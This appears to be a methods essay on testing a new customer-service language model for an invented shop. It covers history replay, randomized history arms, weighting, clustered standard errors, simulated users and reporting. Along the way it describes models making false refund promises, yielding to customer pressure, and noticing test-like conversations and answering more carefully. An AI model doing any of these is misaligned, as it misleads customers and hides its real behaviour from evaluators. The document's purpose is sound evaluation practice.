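Replay can estimate how often a new model fails in real conversations, but it can't show whether the earlier turns cause the failures. People who are thirty messages into a conversation may ask harder questions. A tester can separate the effect of the earlier turns from the difficulty of the questions by adding an experiment that assigns histories to questions at random. The proposal below combines replay with such an experiment, using an invented shop and invented results.

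An online shop uses a language model to answer customers and wants to switch to a newer one. The shop is mainly worried about *false promises*, where the model offers a refund or replacement that the shop's policy does not allow. The policy is in the system prompt, so a grader can check every reply against it.

### Choosing the conversations

The tester first decides which conversations the result should describe. In this example, these are English-language chats with the shop's assistant over the past four weeks, and each customer message counts once. The result will be the share of replies that contain a false promise. If the shop wanted to know what share of customers ever receive one, the tester would need to count customers and score whole conversations.

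The tester then divides the messages by how much conversation comes before them. Opening messages make up 35% of the total, 40% have a medium history of one to nine earlier customer messages, and 25% have a long history of ten or more. The new model receives each history as the shop's software would supply it, including any shortening or summary.

### Four versions of the history

The experiment uses 200 standard questions, such as whether a customer can return opened headphones after 40 days. The tester draws 200 long conversations that customers had with the old model and pairs each one with ten randomly chosen questions, giving 2,000 pairs. The new model answers the question in each pair under four conditions, or *arms*, always with the shop's system prompt.

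| Arm | What comes before the question | False promises (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Nothing | 2.0% |
| Filler | An unrelated conversation with as many turns and tokens as the real one | 2.5% |
| Recorded | The real conversation, with the old model's replies | 5.0% |
| Regenerated | The same customer messages, with replies by the new model | 4.0% |

**Filler against fresh** measures the effect of having a long conversation of any kind in the context. Temkit's factual questions served the same purpose in the experiment on grading.

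The **recorded against filler** comparison measures the combined effect of what the customer and the old model said, such as an hour of complaints from the customer or a refund the model had already offered. It can't separate the effect of the customer's words from that of the model's.

**Regenerated against recorded** measures the effect of replacing a borrowed history with the model's own. The new model answers the customer's messages one at a time, with its own earlier replies in the context. The customer's messages stay unchanged, so some will not fit the new replies, and the comparison includes any effect of that mismatch.

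Of these three differences in the invented results, only the 2.5-point rise from filler to recorded histories is clear, at more than three times its standard error of about 0.7 points. The other two, 0.5 and 1.0 points, have standard errors of about 0.5 and 0.8, so either could be due to chance. The shop could conclude that the content of long chats makes false promises more common, but not that the new model does better with its own replies.

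### Random pairs and natural pairs

Every arm contains the same questions, randomly paired with histories, so a difference between arms must come from the history or from random variation. But random pairing creates unrealistic conversations. For example, a customer who has been arguing about a broken dishwasher might suddenly ask about headphones. The history might affect that question less than it would affect the customer's real next message, which was probably about the dishwasher.

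Replay keeps each message with its original history, but a tester who compares replayed opening messages with late ones cannot tell whether the history caused any difference in the model's behaviour. Customers with simple questions get an answer and leave, so the late messages come disproportionately from people with difficult problems.

A standard question at the end of a real chat may also look like a test because it changes the subject or has unusually tidy wording. If the model detects this and answers more carefully, the experiment will understate the harm from a long history. The tester can check for this by asking a separate copy of the model whether each conversation looks like a test, as Williams and colleagues did. If the copy labels conversations in the recorded arm as tests much more often than unaltered chats, the pairing is too artificial.

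The pairs would be more plausible if the random choice were restricted to questions about the product under discussion. The dishwasher customer might then ask about the warranty. The measured effect would apply to these pairs, which are closer to the ones the shop cares about.

When a message makes sense on its own, the tester can also replay it with and without its original history, so that the two runs differ only in whether that history is included. But most mid-conversation messages don't make sense on their own, and those that do may depend less on what came before.

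None of these methods gives both a realistic rate and a clear cause for every kind of message, so the shop needs replay to estimate the rate and the experiment to identify the cause.

### From three failure rates to one

To estimate how often the new model makes false promises, the tester replays 1,000 real customer messages from each of the three groups with that model, and the grader checks the replies for false promises.

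| History | Share of use | False promises | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (opening message) | 35% | 2% | 0.7 points |
| Medium | 40% | 3% | 1.2 points |
| Long | 25% | 8% | 2.0 points |
| All use | 100% | | 3.9% |

The estimated deployed rate is 3.9%, almost twice the 2% that a test with only fresh contexts would give. Long histories account for a quarter of use but just over half of the false promises. If each message comes from a different conversation, the standard error is 0.34 percentage points and the 95% interval is roughly 3.2% to 4.6%.

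The weights matter because the tester drew equal numbers from groups of unequal size. A simple average of the three rates would be 4.3%. In Tannenbaum's experiment, 53.3% of answers changed materially without the history, but weighting the sources and other groups by their real sizes lowered that share to 44.7%.

Publishing the three rates also lets other people apply their own weights. A shop where 70% of messages open a conversation, 25% have a medium history and 5% have a long one would expect a rate of about 2.6%. This assumes its long chats resemble the first shop's. If they typically run sixty messages instead of fifteen, the 8% rate may not apply.

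The sample will leave out some use entirely. Suppose the tester had to exclude a fifth of the messages because they included photographs or the customers had not agreed to have their data used this way. If the model made false promises twice as often in reply to those messages as to the rest, the true rate would be 4.7%.

In the experiment, putting a recorded history before a standard question raised the rate by 3 points, compared with the 6-point gap between opening messages and those with long histories. If histories affect customers' own questions about as much, they account for about half of the gap, and differences in the questions or the customers account for the rest. Asking customers to start a new chat would then remove at most about half of the gap.

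### How many histories the test needs

The same experiment can measure how often the model gives a complete and correct answer. Suppose it does so in 70% of the 2,000 trials in the recorded arm. If the trials were independent, the standard error would be 1.0 points. But trials that share a history tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between histories. With m trials per history, the variance of the average is larger than it would be with independent trials by a factor called the *design effect*:

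design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.05 and the tester uses only 20 histories with 100 trials each, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The 2,000 trials therefore give about the same precision as 336 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.5 points instead of 1.0. The table compares this design with others.

| Histories | Trials per history | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials | Standard error |
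|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 336 | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 365 | 2.4 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,379 | 1.2 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 points |

Doubling the number of trials with the same 20 histories barely reduces the standard error. Even with unlimited trials, 20 histories give no more precision than 400 independent trials would (20 divided by 0.05). Using 200 histories halves the standard error with the same total number of trials.

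These losses are realistic. Temkit estimated an intraclass correlation of 0.066 among scores for the same test item, which made 8,387 scores equivalent to only about 870 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the standard error on one reading comprehension test tripled after accounting for questions that shared a passage. The test had 9,622 questions but only 588 passages.

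The same problem arises when a tester scores several replies from one conversation. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) searched 202 conversations for measures that correlated with labels such as manipulation. When every turn was treated as independent, 65 correlations seemed significant, but 30 of them (46%) were no longer significant after corrections for the dependence between turns. That share is probably unusually high, since one person supplied 79% of the data and the share was between 0% and 5% in three public dialogue datasets.

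Schessl's correction includes resampling whole conversations. The computer repeatedly draws conversations at random from the sample, keeps each one's turns together, and recalculates the result. The spread of the recalculated results shows the uncertainty. If some customers have several chats, the shop's tester should draw customers instead.

The standard questions are also shared between trials, and the calculation above ignores this. A statistical model can account for both questions and histories by estimating the variation from each separately. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends models of this kind for benchmarks.

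Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the noise, because it can change the behaviour being measured. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions between one third and one, so its average score is 67%. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer and scores 75%. The shop should test the model at the temperature it will use with customers.

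### Oversampling rare failures

Suppose the shop also worries about a much rarer failure, where the model reveals another customer's address. A simple filter marks 2% of chats as risky because they mention an address or a shared account. The model fails in 1 of every 100 risky chats and 1 of every 100,000 others, so the overall rate is about 21 per 100,000 chats.

A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about two failures. If the tester instead draws 5,000 messages from the risky chats and 5,000 from the rest, the sample should contain about 50. The tester then weights the two failure rates by each group's share of use, 2% and 98%. This lowers the standard error of the overall rate from about 14 per 100,000 messages to about 5.

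The method depends on the filter catching most failures. Each failure in a risky chat adds only 0.4 per 100,000 to the estimate, but one failure in an ordinary chat would add almost 20 and roughly double it. If the model failed in 1 in 10,000 ordinary chats, oversampling would reduce the standard error only from about 17 to 14. The tester should therefore report how many failures came from each group.

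### Simulated users

Replaying a single reply would not show the new model making a vague offer and then turning it into a false promise when the customer insists. To see this, the shop needs someone to talk to the new model. A second language model can play the customer much more cheaply than a person can, but studies from 2026 show that such simulated users can be poor substitutes.

#### Simulated customers are too easy to serve

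*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 airline and retail tasks, using the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some. The simulators were more polite than people and gave more information at once. About 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

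The people in that study were playing a role, so they had no reason to give up on a purchase. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in each conversation, a simulator wrote the customer's next message from the same history the real customer had. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. For customers who did buy, the simulator was nearly accurate.

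Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient made it more reluctant on average, but not when playing the right customers. It now made customers who had actually bought something seem too reluctant. A shop that tested its assistant on these simulated customers would learn little about how the assistant treats someone who is about to leave.

#### When simulated users push back

Whether a model makes a false promise may depend on how the customer reacts to a refusal. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compares the user's real next message with simulated ones. The table shows how often real and simulated users disputed the assistant's reply or insisted on their own view.

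| User | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (200 conversations) | 43.4% | 23.6% |

Real people pushed back more when the assistant disagreed with them, but Luna did not. Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it pushed back 21% of the time if another model judged the assistant's position correct and 49% if it judged the position incorrect. For real people, the figures were 19% and 24%. In a test of whether a model gives in to pressure, Luna would therefore push back more often when the model is wrong, which is when the model should change its answer.

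The size of the gap between how often Luna and real people push back is uncertain. After a challenge, Luna often wrote that the assistant had misunderstood the request, which Huang did not count as pushing back. In a model's review of such messages, about half were insistence. Counting half of them would shrink the gap from 12 percentage points to about 5, and counting all of them would remove it.

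Sol and Opus came closer to the human difference in how often they pushed back on challenges and endorsements, but they pushed back too often in both cases. So a tester has to check both the overall level of a behaviour and how it changes with what the assistant does.

#### The choice of simulator

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the customer-service agent and changed only the user simulator. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with one simulator and 75.9% with another. The shop could mistake a difference of this size for an improvement in its assistant.

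An average can also hide errors in a simulator. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which the agent had succeeded half the time overall with simulated users. With American participants, it succeeded 45.2% of the time, which is fairly close. But it succeeded with people on 30.8% of attempts at the tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and on only 39.0% of attempts at those where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Some of these differences are due to chance, because the researchers chose the tasks using only five simulated attempts at each.

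The simulated results also had a larger average error for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points).

#### When the simulated person changes

Simulated users create another problem for a comparison between two assistants. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulator that plays a 30-year-old man talking to one of two health coaches. The simulator may infer that the man is a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, but play someone less active if the coach speaks more generally. The two simulated users then differ even though they began with the same description, and one may be easier to please.

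Random assignment does not prevent this, because the change happens after the conversation starts. Lin and colleagues suggest asking the simulated user about something the assistant could not have changed, such as their race or an earlier habit. If the answers differ between the two assistants by more than chance would explain, the comparison is suspect. Adding relevant details to the original description can reduce the problem, but adding less relevant ones sometimes made it worse.

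The shop could follow Zhou and colleagues' advice and run many conversations with simulated customers, then repeat a smaller set of easy and difficult ones with people. If the old and new assistants rank differently in the two sets, the shop should trust the ranking from the conversations with people, provided there are enough of them. It should not combine the simulated failure rate with the 3.9% from replay, because the two rates come from different customers.

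### Where to spend the budget

Long histories are expensive because the model has to read them again for every trial. If a fresh trial uses 1,000 tokens of input and a long history adds 20,000, then 2,000 trials take 2 million tokens in the fresh arm and 42 million in the recorded arm. Apart from any discount for repeated text, using a new recorded history costs no more than reusing an old one, so there is little reason to use only 20 histories. But with regenerated histories, the new model has to write every earlier reply, so using each history for several questions saves money.

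A team that only wants the deployed rate can skip the experiment and spend its whole budget on replay. If it wants to know the cause but can't run all four arms, it could drop the regenerated arm first, unless the new model's replies are very different from the old one's.

Running more trials won't correct for a bad grader. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models grade 141 replies from a safety test. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 17%. Using three graders and three wordings of the instructions would halve the standard error but require nine times as many grader calls. Adding two more wordings and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5% and require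 120 times the original number of calls.

Messing recommends a small pilot to find the main sources of variation before spending the rest of the budget. The shop's pilot might use 50 histories, four questions after each and two graders. It would give a rough value for ρ, which the example assumed to be 0.05, and show whether the graders agree about what counts as a promise. People should still check a sample of the replies.

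### Fresh contexts and comparisons between models

Many testers would object that fresh contexts are better for comparing models. Every model gets the same short input, other laboratories can repeat the test, and no model scores lower because of an unlucky history.

*Best Practice* (2026) is a guide to automated tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. It treats comparability, realism and cost as separate aims. It says that testers should always grade different models in the same way, but that how far they should standardise the models' inputs depends on what they want to learn.

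Fresh contexts work well for comparing models on graduate-level science or tracking a benchmark over several years. They are a weaker basis for choosing the shop's assistant, because long chats can degrade one model's performance more than another's and reverse their ranking, as in the earlier example of models A and B.

A tester can compare two models fairly by giving both the same recorded histories and questions, then calculating the difference between their scores on each history-question pair. Miller recommends this *paired* analysis because it removes the variation in difficulty that the models share. If each model scores 70% on 2,000 independent trials and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 1.4 to 1.0 points. If a history makes a question harder by the same amount for both models, that effect also cancels out.

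If one of the candidate models wrote the replies in the recorded histories, only its competitor has to continue from another model's replies. The regenerated arm corrects this by having each model write its own replies, but the models then no longer receive identical inputs. If the ranking is the same in both arms, which model wrote the replies probably doesn't matter to the choice between the candidates.

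The design already includes an arm with fresh contexts, so the shop can still report a conventional comparison. If the other arms produce similar results, later tests of similar models could use fresh contexts alone, with an occasional check on long histories.

### What the report should disclose

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, its method, the model's settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. For a test that involves conversation history, this should include:

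- the product, dates and users that the result describes, what the tester excluded, and whether each message, conversation or user counts once;
- the system prompt, the temperature, and any shortening, summary or memory that changed the history;
- who wrote the earlier replies, and whether the questions and histories were natural or random pairs;
- the result for each type of history, with the weights used to combine them;
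- the number of trials and of different questions, histories and users, with a standard error that allows for sharing;
- the grading model, its instructions, and how often it agreed with people;
- the model and prompt behind any simulated users, and how their behaviour compared with that of real users;
- the tester's relationship with the developer.

Some of this material has to stay private. ISED advises against publishing whole test sets because developers may train later models on them. Real histories also contain customers' personal details. Tannenbaum kept the conversations private and published only the scores, weights and other measures for each case, so outsiders can check the calculations but not the grader's reading of the conversations. The shop could do the same and let an independent tester read a sample of the conversations under a confidentiality agreement.
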